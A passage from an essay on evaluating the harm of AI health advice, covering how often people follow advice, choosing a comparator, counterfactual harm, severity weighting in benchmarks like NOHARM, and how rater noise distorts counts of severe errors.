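However, 73% may be too high an estimate of how often people follow a single recommendation. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who followed only one could fairly say they had followed the advice. People may also misremember, or give the answer they think the researchers want. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice about their hobbies.

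The advice in the trial was also mostly harmless, because a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful before participants saw it. The trial therefore can't show how often people follow harmful advice.

Reviewers can safely leave uptake out of a ranking only if people follow all kinds of advice about equally often. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, AI graders estimated the stakes of the advice from how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. The trial found no clear link between stakes and uptake, and even for high-stakes advice more than 60% of people said they had followed it. This gives some support to using one uptake figure for all advice, although the researchers didn't experimentally vary the stakes.

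Other evidence suggests that whether people follow advice does depend on the advice itself. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI if the justification was poor. That may protect users from obviously badly argued advice, but they have little reason to doubt a short, confident statement that ibuprofen is fine.

People may also prefer advice that gives them something to do. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants who read chatbot transcripts repeatedly interpreted advice to rest as inaction, because they expected medical advice to end in a treatment. If people act on that preference, they will follow a wrong answer recommending tablets more often than a correct one recommending rest. But the study measured what people found acceptable, not what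 they went on to do.

### What hospital records show

Records don't rely on people's own accounts. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some outpatients at a hospital in Sichuan, China, a chatbot to use before their appointment. Patients used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17%. Everyone in the British trial had a conversation because the researchers asked them to, so its 73% excludes people who would never have started one.

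The Chinese chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but when it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. In line with this pattern, patients who were free to use the chatbot received fewer prescriptions and more tests. The share of their visits that led to a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower than the control group's 87%, and the share that included tests was 2.7 points higher than the control group's 23%.

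Only 17% of these patients used the chatbot, so the effect on them must have been larger than the average effect. If the offer made no difference to the other patients, dividing the average effect by 17% gives a fall of about 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of about 16 points in tests among those who used it. These figures apply only to patients who choose to use a chatbot, who in this hospital were more often young, male and employed.

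The 27-point difference between the groups measures how much the chatbot changed prescribing, which a survey can't do. A patient who would have refused antibiotics anyway could truthfully report in a survey that they had followed the chatbot's advice, but they would add nothing to the difference. The difference doesn't measure how many patients followed the advice, because doctors also influenced the outcome. Prescriptions fell mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

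The chatbot may also have affected whether patients followed their doctor's advice. Those with access to it reported being less likely to do so, although the survey was small and some of its estimates were imprecise. A reviewer rating the chatbot's answers one by one would not see this effect.

Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, but they can't say whether patients were better off overall. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, and others may have been useful.

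### When doctors leave out good advice

Doctors don't adopt everything an AI suggests either. After testing AI systems on NOHARM, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, which gave 606 responses, and worked on two cases under each of three conditions:

- Conventional resources: internet search and medical references, but no AI tools.
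- AI-assisted: a chat window with GPT-5.4.
- Any resource: whatever the physician wanted, including commercial medical AI tools.

The researchers scored the plans with the same marking scheme they used for the AI systems. The physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. But some barely used the AI, and those who did use it averaged only 1.8 messages per case. Even with AI help, the physicians scored below the leading models working alone.

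One reason, as the transcripts show, is that the physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers. The score also penalises inappropriate actions, so the good suggestions they ignored would have raised it more than the bad ones they avoided would have lowered it. However, no patient received the care in these plans.

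Low uptake therefore isn't automatically safe. Suppose that if everyone followed an assistant's advice, its good answers would prevent 30 injuries and its bad answers would cause 10. If people follow only 40% of its answers, good or bad, it prevents 12 injuries and causes 4. A reviewer who counts only the injuries caused will see an improvement from 10 to 4, but the net number prevented falls from 20 to 8.

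Lower uptake helps only if people reject bad advice more often than good advice. If they follow 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, the assistant prevents 27 injuries and causes two. Uptake studies would be much more useful if they reported these two rates separately.

### Is an AI system better than doing nothing?

Even perfect data on whether people followed the advice would not show how much harm it caused, because that also depends on what would have happened without it. One possible comparison is the "Do Nothing" response that Wu and colleagues scored for NOHARM. It did worse than every AI system, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

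An empty plan can't recommend anything dangerous, so all of its potential harm comes from omissions. That makes it easy to beat on cases where a doctor was worried enough to consult a specialist. Without AI, the doctor would usually wait for the specialist's reply or act on their own judgement, so the physicians using conventional resources are a more realistic comparator than an empty plan.

The choice of comparison also changes what counts as harm. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a test. An omission does no harm compared with doing nothing, because the patient would have missed the test either way, but it may be very harmful compared with a specialist's full advice. NOHARM's marking scheme uses the specialist standard to identify errors, and the "Do Nothing" response gives readers a baseline for judging how serious the errors are.

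### When does an omission hurt someone?

In the earlier example, where the assistant ignores black stools and talks only about back exercises, the omission makes the person worse off only if the answer leads them not to call a doctor when they otherwise would have. The answer changes nothing if they would never have called, or if they call anyway because they don't treat it as complete.

Suppose an AI answer leaves out the advice to call a doctor. If 60% of readers would otherwise have called, and the answer reassures a quarter of those people enough that they don't, then 15% of readers miss a call they would have made. Rating the answer's severity as if everyone followed it counts 100% of readers as having missed that call.

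For the 40% who would never have called, it is debatable whether the assistant harmed them or just failed to help. Richens and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example in which Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happier. Most people would say that Alice has failed to benefit Bob, not that she has harmed him. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, keeping the clubs does harm him. The two cases differ in the default action, which is to keep the clubs in the first and to hand them over in the second.

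An AI assistant could be compared to either Alice. If a developer promotes it as a source of health advice, the shop seems the better comparison, because users can reasonably expect a warning about a symptom they have just described. The shop comparison is weaker for a general chatbot that someone happens to ask about exercises.

### Counting only the losses

In simplified form, the formula that Richens and colleagues give for the harm of action a, when the outcome is y, is

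h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y* is an outcome the person might have had under the default action, P is its probability given what happened, and U is how good an outcome is for that person. The "max" keeps only the outcomes in which the person would have been better off under the default action, so a gain for one person can't cancel a loss for another. Benefit uses the same formula with the two outcomes swapped. Averaged over everyone, benefit minus harm equals the average effect of the action.

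The earlier example of two treatments shows how this works. Half the patients survive without treatment, and 80% survive with either one:

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without treatment | 50% | 40% |
| Survives only because of treatment (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Dies only because of treatment (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Dies with or without treatment | 20% | 10% |
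| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

A trial can't fill in this table, because no patient is both treated and untreated. It can show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, but many tables fit those two figures. Treatment could kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, or it could kill as many as 20% of all patients and save 50%. A larger trial would measure the two survival rates more precisely without narrowing that range.

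Knowing why patients die can settle the question. In this example, the deaths under treatment 2 come from an allergy that affects 20% of patients. If doctors can test for the allergy, a trial will show that all allergic patients die with the treatment, while half survive without it. Treatment 2 therefore kills the half of allergic patients who would otherwise have lived, or 10% of all patients.

The same uncertainty affects the ibuprofen answer, but it matters less. There are roughly twelve major bleeds per 10,000 courses with the painkiller, and anywhere from seven or eight to all twelve of them could be bleeds that would not have happened without it. The number would be more than seven or eight only if the painkiller also prevented some bleeds, which seems unlikely.

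*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes defining harm relative to a default level of well-being rather than a default action. An action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when another action could have left them better off. A reviewer could set the level at "no major bleed" and avoid arguing about what the person would otherwise have done.

Richens and colleagues object that this approach counts too much as harm because it allows comparison with any available action. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, but 16% of patients would die with it and survive with treatment 2. Those deaths would count as harm even though treatment 1 only failed to prevent them. The equivalent for AI advice would be comparing every answer with the best one anybody could have given.

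### People who would have been right alone

The same idea can apply to decisions, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study tools that cut a long list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, to a shortlist from which the user must choose. The tool does harm when someone who would have answered correctly without it chooses a wrong answer with it.

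Suppose an expert working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, and the shortlist leaves out the correct answer in four of those 70. The tool causes at least four errors the expert would not have made, even if total accuracy rises to 80 because the shortlist helps in other cases. In tests with real human predictions, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

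The harm is exactly four cases only if a shortlist containing the right answer never misleads someone who would have found it unaided. Nobody can test that assumption directly, because we can't observe what the same person would have done on the same case without the shortlist. A weaker assumption is that people do at least as well on average with a shortlist that contains the right answer. This can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm. If the shortlist contains the right answer in 25 of the 30 cases the expert gets wrong alone, the harm could be anywhere from 4 to 29 cases.

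One practical advantage of their definition is that a developer can estimate the harm before releasing the tool, because the definition starts from people working without it. The definition by Richens and colleagues starts from what happened after the action.

Chatbot users don't have to choose from a shortlist, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them. But researchers could borrow the approach by asking people on warfarin what they would take for a sore back, showing them the assistant's answer, and asking again. The answer has misled someone who switches from paracetamol to ibuprofen, but not someone who chose ibuprofen both times. Committing to a first choice might make people reluctant to change their minds, so a separate group that sees the assistant's answer straight away would be a useful check.

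Testing the model alone is not enough because, as Lopez and colleagues point out, a model that does well by itself may not make the public any better at identifying a condition or choosing where to seek care.

### Three comparators for the warfarin answer

The table compares the ibuprofen answer with three things the person might have done instead. It assumes that everyone follows the wrong answer and that ibuprofen never prevents a bleed. The shares in the second column are invented, and the bleed counts are based on the British figure of about 7.6 extra major bleeds per 10,000 ten-day courses.

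| Without the assistant, the person would have | Share who would have taken ibuprofen anyway | Additional major bleeds per 10,000 people | Harm if the assistant also ignores black stools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done nothing and taken no tablets | 0% | 7.6 | None |
| Searched the web | 40% | 4.6 | Only if the search would have led them to a doctor |
| Asked a pharmacist | 5% | 7.2 | Likely, if they would have mentioned the symptom |

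Doing nothing and asking a pharmacist give similar results for bleeds, because few people would take ibuprofen in either case, but very different results for the omission. They also differ on pain, since a pharmacist would probably suggest paracetamol, while someone who does nothing still has a sore back. Doing nothing is also different from asking nobody, because a person who asks nobody may well take ibuprofen from the cabinet.

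The assistant looks least harmful when compared with a web search, because a web search is the least reliable alternative. A good answer from the assistant would also get more credit in that comparison. If the assistant recommended paracetamol and everyone followed the advice, it would prevent about three major bleeds per 10,000 people compared with a web search, but none compared with doing nothing.

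A bad answer may still seem harmful even if the person would have found the same mistake elsewhere. Richens and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. Bob is no worse off overall, but Alice still did something harmful. They separate total harm, which takes Eve into account, from direct harm, which leaves her out. For the 40% who would have taken ibuprofen after a web search, the assistant's answer does direct harm but no total harm. Total harm is more useful for deciding whether people are better off with the assistant, and direct harm for deciding whether its answer needs fixing.

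The choice of comparator can change which of two assistants looks more harmful. Suppose that in 100 conversations, one assistant recommends something dangerous once and never leaves anything out, while the other never recommends anything dangerous but misses an urgent symptom five times. Compared with doing nothing, the first harms one person and the second harms nobody. Compared with a pharmacist who would have caught all five symptoms, the first still harms one person, but the second harms up to five.

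No single comparator is right for every user. Wu and colleagues point out that many areas have little access to specialists, and someone who can't reach a pharmacist loses nothing when an assistant gives worse advice than a pharmacist would. A developer could ask a sample of users, before they see the answer, what they would do if the assistant were unavailable. Until that information exists, evaluators could compare results with both doing nothing and competent professional advice, so that readers can see how much the estimated harm depends on the comparator.

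## What rating errors and weights do to a safety score

Suppose reviewers have agreed on a comparator and rated every error that two AI systems made in a test. If one system made fewer errors at every level of severity, it did better. But if it made fewer severe errors and more moderate ones, someone has to decide how many moderate errors are as bad as a severe one. The comparison of the warfarin and vinegar answers already relied on such a decision when it counted a serious bleed as 24 times as bad as an irritated rash, the same ratio that NOHARM uses between severe and mild errors.

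### How NOHARM adds up errors

In the first version of NOHARM, from 2025, Wu and colleagues gave each case a Safety score. They multiplied the number of errors at each level by that level's weight, added the results, and capped the total at the weight of one severe error:

H = min(w_severe, Σ w × c)

Safety = 1 − H / w_severe

Here w is the weight for a severity level, c is the number of errors at that level, and H is the harm counted for the case. A case without errors scores 1, and a case with a severe error scores 0. A system's Safety is its average score over the 100 cases.

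The cap stops a few disastrous cases from dominating the average, and it makes some sense because the harm one patient can suffer has a limit. But it gives the same score to plans that most doctors would probably not consider equally dangerous. NOHARM's current weights are 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one. Three moderate errors in one case add up to 24, so the case scores 0, the same as a case with one severe error. A case with five severe errors also scores 0, so fixing four of them wouldn't improve a developer's score.

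Safety ranged from 46.1% to 69.5% among the 31 models in that version, all now out of date. Severe errors account for only part of the points lost. No model made a severe error in more than 22.2% of cases, and each of those cases could lower the score by at most one percentage point. The lowest-scoring model lost 53.9 points, so at least 31.7 of them came from cases with only mild or moderate errors.

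A safety ranking can also depend on whether researchers count severe errors or the cases that contain them. The first version included a response that recommended only reassurance in every case. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than the two worst models, which made about 40 each. But reassurance led to a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model did, because the models' severe errors fell in fewer cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing had more potential for harm than every model, which is true of the share of cases but not of the number of severe errors.

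The current version of NOHARM has no such cap. It uses a severity-weighted F1 score. Recall is the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended, and precision is the share of its recommendations that were appropriate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. In a weighted version, each action counts in proportion to its weight.

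For example, suppose a patient needs seven things done. Leaving out one of them would do severe harm, leaving out either of two others would do moderate harm, and leaving out any of the remaining four would do mild harm. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. The table compares two plans that recommend nothing inappropriate, so both have a precision of 1:

| Plan | Recall, unweighted | F1, unweighted | Recall, weighted | F1, weighted |
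|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes everything except the critical action | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Includes only the critical action | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Without weights, the plan that misses the critical action scores far better, which is a good reason to use them. But even with weights, good advice can offset dangerous advice, as it can with HealthBench's points. If a third plan includes all seven actions and adds one that could do severe harm, its weighted precision is 44 / 68, or 0.65, and its F1 is 0.79. It scores higher than both other plans even though it is the only one that recommends something dangerous.

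Longer answers also tend to have higher weighted recall because they mention more actions. Wu and colleagues correct for this by penalising answers longer than 1,573 characters.

### One severe error against four moderate ones

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in a plain sum. Suppose one system makes a single severe error and another makes four moderate ones:

| | Total at 1:8:24 | Total at 1:4:24 |
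|---|---|---|
| One severe error | 24 | 24 |
| Four moderate errors | 32 | 16 |

The system with the severe error looks safer under NOHARM's weights, but more dangerous if a moderate error counts for 4 instead of 8. A doctor could defend either set of weights, since "moderate" covers harms from a longer hospital stay to a lasting loss of function.

The cap in NOHARM's first version makes the result also depend on how the errors are spread across cases. With weights of 1:8:24, if all four moderate errors are in one case, the cap reduces their total from 32 to 24, and that system ties with the one that made the severe error. If they are in four different cases, the cap has no effect, and over ten cases the system with the severe error scores 0.90 against the other's 0.87.

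When two systems make the same number of mild errors, the point at which their order changes is the difference in their moderate errors divided by the difference in their severe errors. If one system makes 12 severe and 60 moderate errors, and the other makes 15 severe and 45 moderate, the answer is 15 / 3, or 5. The first system is safer if a severe error is more than five times as bad as a moderate one. Readers who would never accept a particular set of weights can still say whether they think a severe error is more or less than five times as bad.

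Moderate errors can add more to a weighted total than severe ones, even though each severe error has a weight of 24, because moderate errors are much more common. In NOHARM's first version, the fewest severe errors any model made was about 12, and the fewest moderate errors was about 57. A model with both counts would get 283 points from severe errors and 457 from moderate ones. The highest counts, about 40 and 181, give a similar split. In a plain sum at these weights, severe errors outweigh moderate ones only if there is more than one severe error for every three moderate ones.

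### Why stable rankings don't validate the weights

Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1:8:24 by a grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the lowest weights at which the ranking of systems was stable, measured by a Kendall's tau of 0.95. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in the opposite order. At 0.95, 97.5% of the pairs keep their order. With 31 systems, about 12 of the 465 pairs would swap.

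A stable ranking is useful because it shows that most comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. But it doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as three moderate ones. If every system that makes more severe errors also makes more moderate and mild ones, any weights will produce the same ranking. Researchers could then report a stable ranking with weights of 1:2:3 or 1:100:10,000, although these imply very different views of harm.

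Large weights on severe errors also tend to stabilize the ranking of systems by themselves. Once severe errors dominate the total, the systems are already ranked by them, so increasing the weight further hardly changes the order.

The choice of weights matters only for the few pairs that do swap. These are systems with different kinds of errors, such as a cautious assistant that leaves out a lot of minor advice and a confident one that occasionally recommends something lethal. A tau of 0.95 across the whole list is little help to a developer choosing between those two. Some differences in rank may also be due to chance. The six models with the fewest severe errors in NOHARM's first version were statistically indistinguishable.

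Even when the ranking of two systems is reliable, the size of the gap between their scores depends on the weights. In the first version, the best model scored 9.7 points higher on Safety than ten generalist physicians working without AI. With weights of 1:8:24, a gap of that size could mean that the model made a severe error in about ten fewer cases per 100, or that the two were equal on severe errors and the model avoided one moderate error in each of about 29 cases per 100.

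### Weights taken from what happened to patients

Wu and colleagues based their Safety score partly on a measure that American hospitals have used for years. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025) combines ten kinds of complication, such as pressure ulcers, falls that break a bone, and sepsis after surgery. For each kind, it compares a hospital's number of cases with the number expected for similar patients. The overall score is an average of these ratios, weighted by how much harm each complication does and how common it is nationally.

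The harm part doesn't come from asking a panel how bad a complication sounds. Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research*, used records of 6.5 million Medicare patients to compare those who had each complication with similar patients who didn't. They measured how much more often the first group died, returned to hospital or needed long-term care. They then multiplied each excess risk by the outcome's disutility, a number from 0 for no loss to 1 for death, and added the results. For bleeding after surgery, the sum is roughly:

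| Outcome | Excess risk | Disutility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 4.5% | 1 | 0.045 |
| Stay of 26 days or more in a nursing facility | 3.1% | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| All other outcomes | | | 0.004 |
| Harm weight | | | 0.057 |

This is the formula for expected harm, with measured probabilities in place of guesses. Deaths make up about four-fifths of the total even though fewer than one patient in 20 dies because of the bleeding.

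Before this change, AHRQ weighted complications only by how common they were. Accidental punctures during surgery made up 43.9% of the total weight and broken hips 0.18%. AHRQ changed some definitions at the same time, but Zrelak and colleagues also calculated the weights that frequency alone would have given under the new definitions. Compared with those weights, counting harm lowers bleeding's share from 25.7% to 8.5% and raises sepsis's share from 12.0% to 21.6%.

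The calculation still relies partly on opinion, because published disutilities existed for only some of the outcomes. For the rest, eight physicians and three nurses ranked the outcomes from best to worst, and one of the researchers used a curve to turn the rankings into numbers. Several values were then changed because they seemed too high for such short-lived harms. But the clinicians only had to judge how bad an outcome is to live with, not guess how often it happens.

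The excess risks may be overestimated for some complications. Patients with a pressure ulcer were 27 percentage points more likely to die within 180 days than similar patients without one. Some of them were probably frailer in ways the records didn't show, so the ulcer may not have caused all of the extra deaths. Patients with kidney injury were 11 percentage points less likely to return to hospital within a year, most likely because more of them had died. Zrelak and colleagues counted apparent benefits like this one as zero.

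They also tested how much the disutilities matter by changing them at random by up to 15% in 1,000 trials. More than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. Like NOHARM's tau, this is evidence of stability, but a 15% change is much smaller than the difference between 8 and 4 for a moderate error.

An AI evaluation can't copy the whole method, because a bad answer isn't yet a complication, but it could borrow the medical half. As a rough illustration, suppose a major bleed from ibuprofen and warfarin does as much harm as bleeding after surgery, which has a harm weight of 0.057. The British records suggest 7.6 additional major bleeds per 10,000 courses, which would equal the harm of about one death for every 23,000 people who follow the advice. Bleeds from these drugs may well be more or less deadly than bleeds after surgery. A pharmacist could correct the 0.057 with better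 data, but nobody can look up whether 24 is the right weight for "severe".

AHRQ's treatment of small hospitals would be easier to copy. A hospital with few patients can have a very good or very bad year by luck, so AHRQ moves that hospital's ratio towards the average, and does so more when there is less data. An AI system that makes three severe errors in 100 cases has the same problem, since it could easily have made one or six.

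### Weights that researchers choose themselves

Most AI evaluations have no outcome data, so their designers choose the weights. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests AI systems that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients, and scores their safety from 0 to 100. Approving an unsupported therapy has the largest weight, 0.30. Abstaining when the evidence is unclear and spotting missing information have 0.20 each, and the rest goes to catching specific errors such as a wrong drug. The stated basis for the weights is "clinical risk priority", since a false approval endorses a therapy that may do harm.

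That ordering is sensible, but the weights apply to error rates, so the penalty for a single error depends on how many cases of its kind are in the test. Suppose a test had five unsupported therapies, weighted 0.30, and 50 cases with missing information, weighted 0.20. One false approval would lower the score by 6 points and one overlooked gap would lower it by 0.4, so the false approval would count 15 times as much. With equal numbers of both kinds, it would count only 1.5 times as much, so a reader needs the case counts to work out the ratio.

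Severity weights are also used outside medicine. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests an AI assistant on building rules, with weights of 3 for questions about life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for everything else. The weights changed the error rate by only about 4%, when they could have changed it by about 17%. In 87 of the 95 test runs with full records, there was no clear sign that errors were concentrated on the more heavily weighted questions.

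Weighting raises an error rate only if a system errs more often on the serious questions, and this assistant's errors were spread fairly evenly. That is reassuring about the assistant, but weights of 3, 2 and 1 are also too close together to change the rate much. The weights also depend on the question rather than how wrong the answer is, so a slightly wrong answer about a fire exit counts as much as a lethal one.

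For financial advice, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has a severity scale from 1 to 7 that covers both financial and health harms. Level 7 includes death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin. Level 6 includes serious injury and bankruptcy, level 5 includes job loss and major debt, and level 1 means essentially no harm. The scale could also fit some legal mistakes, since foreclosure is at level 6 and housing instability at level 5. For mental-health advice, the scale has only general terms such as "severe health crisis".

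Putting money and health on one scale lets a single evaluation cover both, but people who would accept bankruptcy to save their life may object to seeing ruin and death at the same level. Averaging the ratings also turns them into weights. On a seven-point scale, death then counts only a sixth more than bankruptcy and seven times as much as no meaningful harm. An evaluator who reports the average may not realize that equal steps are a choice of weights, and probably a poor one.

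Other scores outside medicine don't weight mistakes directly by severity. In PRBench, for example, a dangerous mistake loses more points only if the experts considered danger when they set the point values.

### How noise changes the number of severe errors

Even perfect weights give a misleading score if the counts they multiply are wrong. Suppose a panel labels 1,000 errors, of which 50 (5%) are truly severe. Each rater recognises 70% of the severe errors and wrongly calls 10% of the others severe. A single rater will correctly label 35 errors as severe and wrongly label 95 more, so severe errors will seem to make up 13% of the total instead of 5%. The false alarms outnumber the correct labels because there are 19 times as many non-severe errors as severe ones.

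If the raters judge independently, the result depends heavily on how many of them have to agree:

| Rule for calling an error severe | Labelled severe | Truly severe | False alarms | Severe errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 130 | 35 | 95 | 15 |
| Either of two raters is enough | 226 | 46 | 180 | 4 |
| Two of three raters agree | 66 | 39 | 27 | 11 |
| All three raters agree | 18 | 17 | 1 | 33 |

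The same raters could therefore report that 1.8% of errors are severe under the unanimous rule, which Wu and colleagues used, or 22.6% under the either-of-two rule, which Lopez and colleagues used.

Reviews of hospital deaths show the same inflation with real data. *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) analysed the American deaths that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later used. Reviewers rated 6.0% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable. After adjusting for the variability and skew of the ratings and for the patients' prognosis, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived three months in good cognitive health with the best care.

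Noise explains only part of that drop, because many of the patients were so ill that better care would not have kept them alive for three months. The later correction by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusts only for noise, and it left under 1% of deaths rated preventable.

A reply published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suggested that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that medical error was less common than people claimed. It also noted that their 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study. That motive is hard to test. The similarity of the two figures is weaker support than it seems, because neither is corrected for noise in the reviewers' ratings, and two studies with equally noisy reviewers can agree closely and both be too high.

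Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) used simulations to measure how rating errors affect an estimated rate. When the majority of three reviewers decided each case, and their average rating had a reliability of about 0.45, the estimated rate could be 50% to 100% higher than the rate from a very reliable measure, such as 50 reviewers per case. This overestimate generally occurs when the true rate is below 20%, as the rate of severe errors probably is in most AI tests.

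Noise can also make a rare category look too small. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four physicians rate the preventability of each of 480 deaths in Ottawa from 0 to 100. Of the ratings, 80% were 0 and only 2.6% were above 50. A statistical model put 8.4% of the deaths in a group the researchers called "possibly preventable". A single physician would rate a death in that group above 50 only 25% of the time, compared with 0.6% of the time for the other deaths.

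Per 1,000 deaths, those figures imply about 63 missed cases and only five or six false alarms, so these physicians would understate how common possibly preventable deaths are. Raters whose false alarms outnumber their misses would overstate a rare category. The estimates are uncertain, and Kobewka and colleagues stress that better care would have prevented only some of the deaths in the group. Requiring unanimity would miss even more cases. By these estimates, three such physicians judging independently would unanimously flag fewer than 2% of the possibly preventable deaths.

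### What the unanimity rule does to NOHARM's score

Under a unanimity rule like NOHARM's, the invented panel misses 33 of the 50 severe errors. NOHARM moves those 33 down one level rather than dropping them from the score. If the raters who missed them called them moderate, each counts for 8 instead of 24. The 50 severe errors then contribute 672 to a weighted sum instead of 1,200, or 56% of what they should. So changing the panel rule can have a similar effect to changing the weights, although researchers usually present the weights as a judgement about harm and the panel rule as a technical detail.

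This would do little damage to a ranking if it happened equally to every system, but some severe errors are easier to recognise than others. Suppose two systems each make ten severe errors. One recommends obvious overdoses, which all three raters always call severe. The other fails to mention warning signs, which each rater recognises as severe 70% of the time. The first system's errors add up to 240 and the second's to about 135, although the two systems are equally dangerous. This could matter a lot for NOHARM, where most severe errors are omissions.

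Researchers can correct for noise without knowing which errors are truly severe. Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* reviews methods for estimating how often raters are wrong when no definitive answer exists. The invented panel shows why this can work. Of its 1,000 errors, about 694 would get no severe label, 240 would get one, 48 would get two and 18 would get all three. If the raters are independent and equally good, only one plausible combination of rates produces that pattern. In that combination, 5% of errors are truly severe, and each rater recognises 70% of those and wrongly labels 10% of the rest as severe.

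Two raters are not enough for this calculation, because the counts of zero, one and two labels give only two independent equations for three unknowns. The result will also be wrong if the raters tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement then counts in the model as evidence that the errors they rated are severe.

### What to publish with a score

An evaluator who publishes only a final score leaves readers unable to change the weights, the panel rule or the comparator. Publishing a few more facts would let them do all three. The table shows what a report on an invented health assistant might include:

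| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Errors at each level | 150 mild, 60 moderate and 12 severe in 1,000 conversations |
| Conversations with at least one severe error | 9 |
| Assumption about uptake | Every user follows the advice, and nobody corrects it |
| Comparator | A pharmacist's advice, with results for no advice alongside |
| Panel rule | Severe if two of three raters agree; 5 severe errors if all three must agree, 41 if one is enough |
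| Individual ratings | A file with each rater's label for each error |
| Results under other weights | Second of five systems at 1:8:24, third at 1:4:24 |

The counts matter most because they can't be recovered from a score. A weighted total of 24 could come from one severe error, three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Separate counts for omissions and recommendations would also help, because the harm of an omission depends so much on the comparator.

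Before multiplying a score by the probability that users follow the advice, readers need to know whether the raters already allowed for the chance that users would ignore it. If they did, multiplying would count that chance twice. An evaluator who included this probability should give the figure and its source, so that someone with a better figure can replace it.

Publishing individual ratings takes little extra work, since they already exist. Readers could then apply Lopez and colleagues' rule to NOHARM's cases, or NOHARM's rule to Lopez and colleagues' cases, and correct the number of severe errors for noise. Evaluators who worry that developers will train their systems on the answers can release the ratings under case numbers and keep the cases private.

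If results are reported under several weightings, the weightings should differ enough to reflect real disagreement about harm, such as 1:2:4, 1:8:24 and 1:30:1,000. Results will nearly always look stable if the weights change only slightly. When comparing only two systems, it is simpler to report the ratio of weights at which their order changes. If a severe error must count five times as much as a moderate one for the order to change, a hospital choosing between the systems could ask its doctors whether they would rather see one extra severe error or five extra moderate ones.
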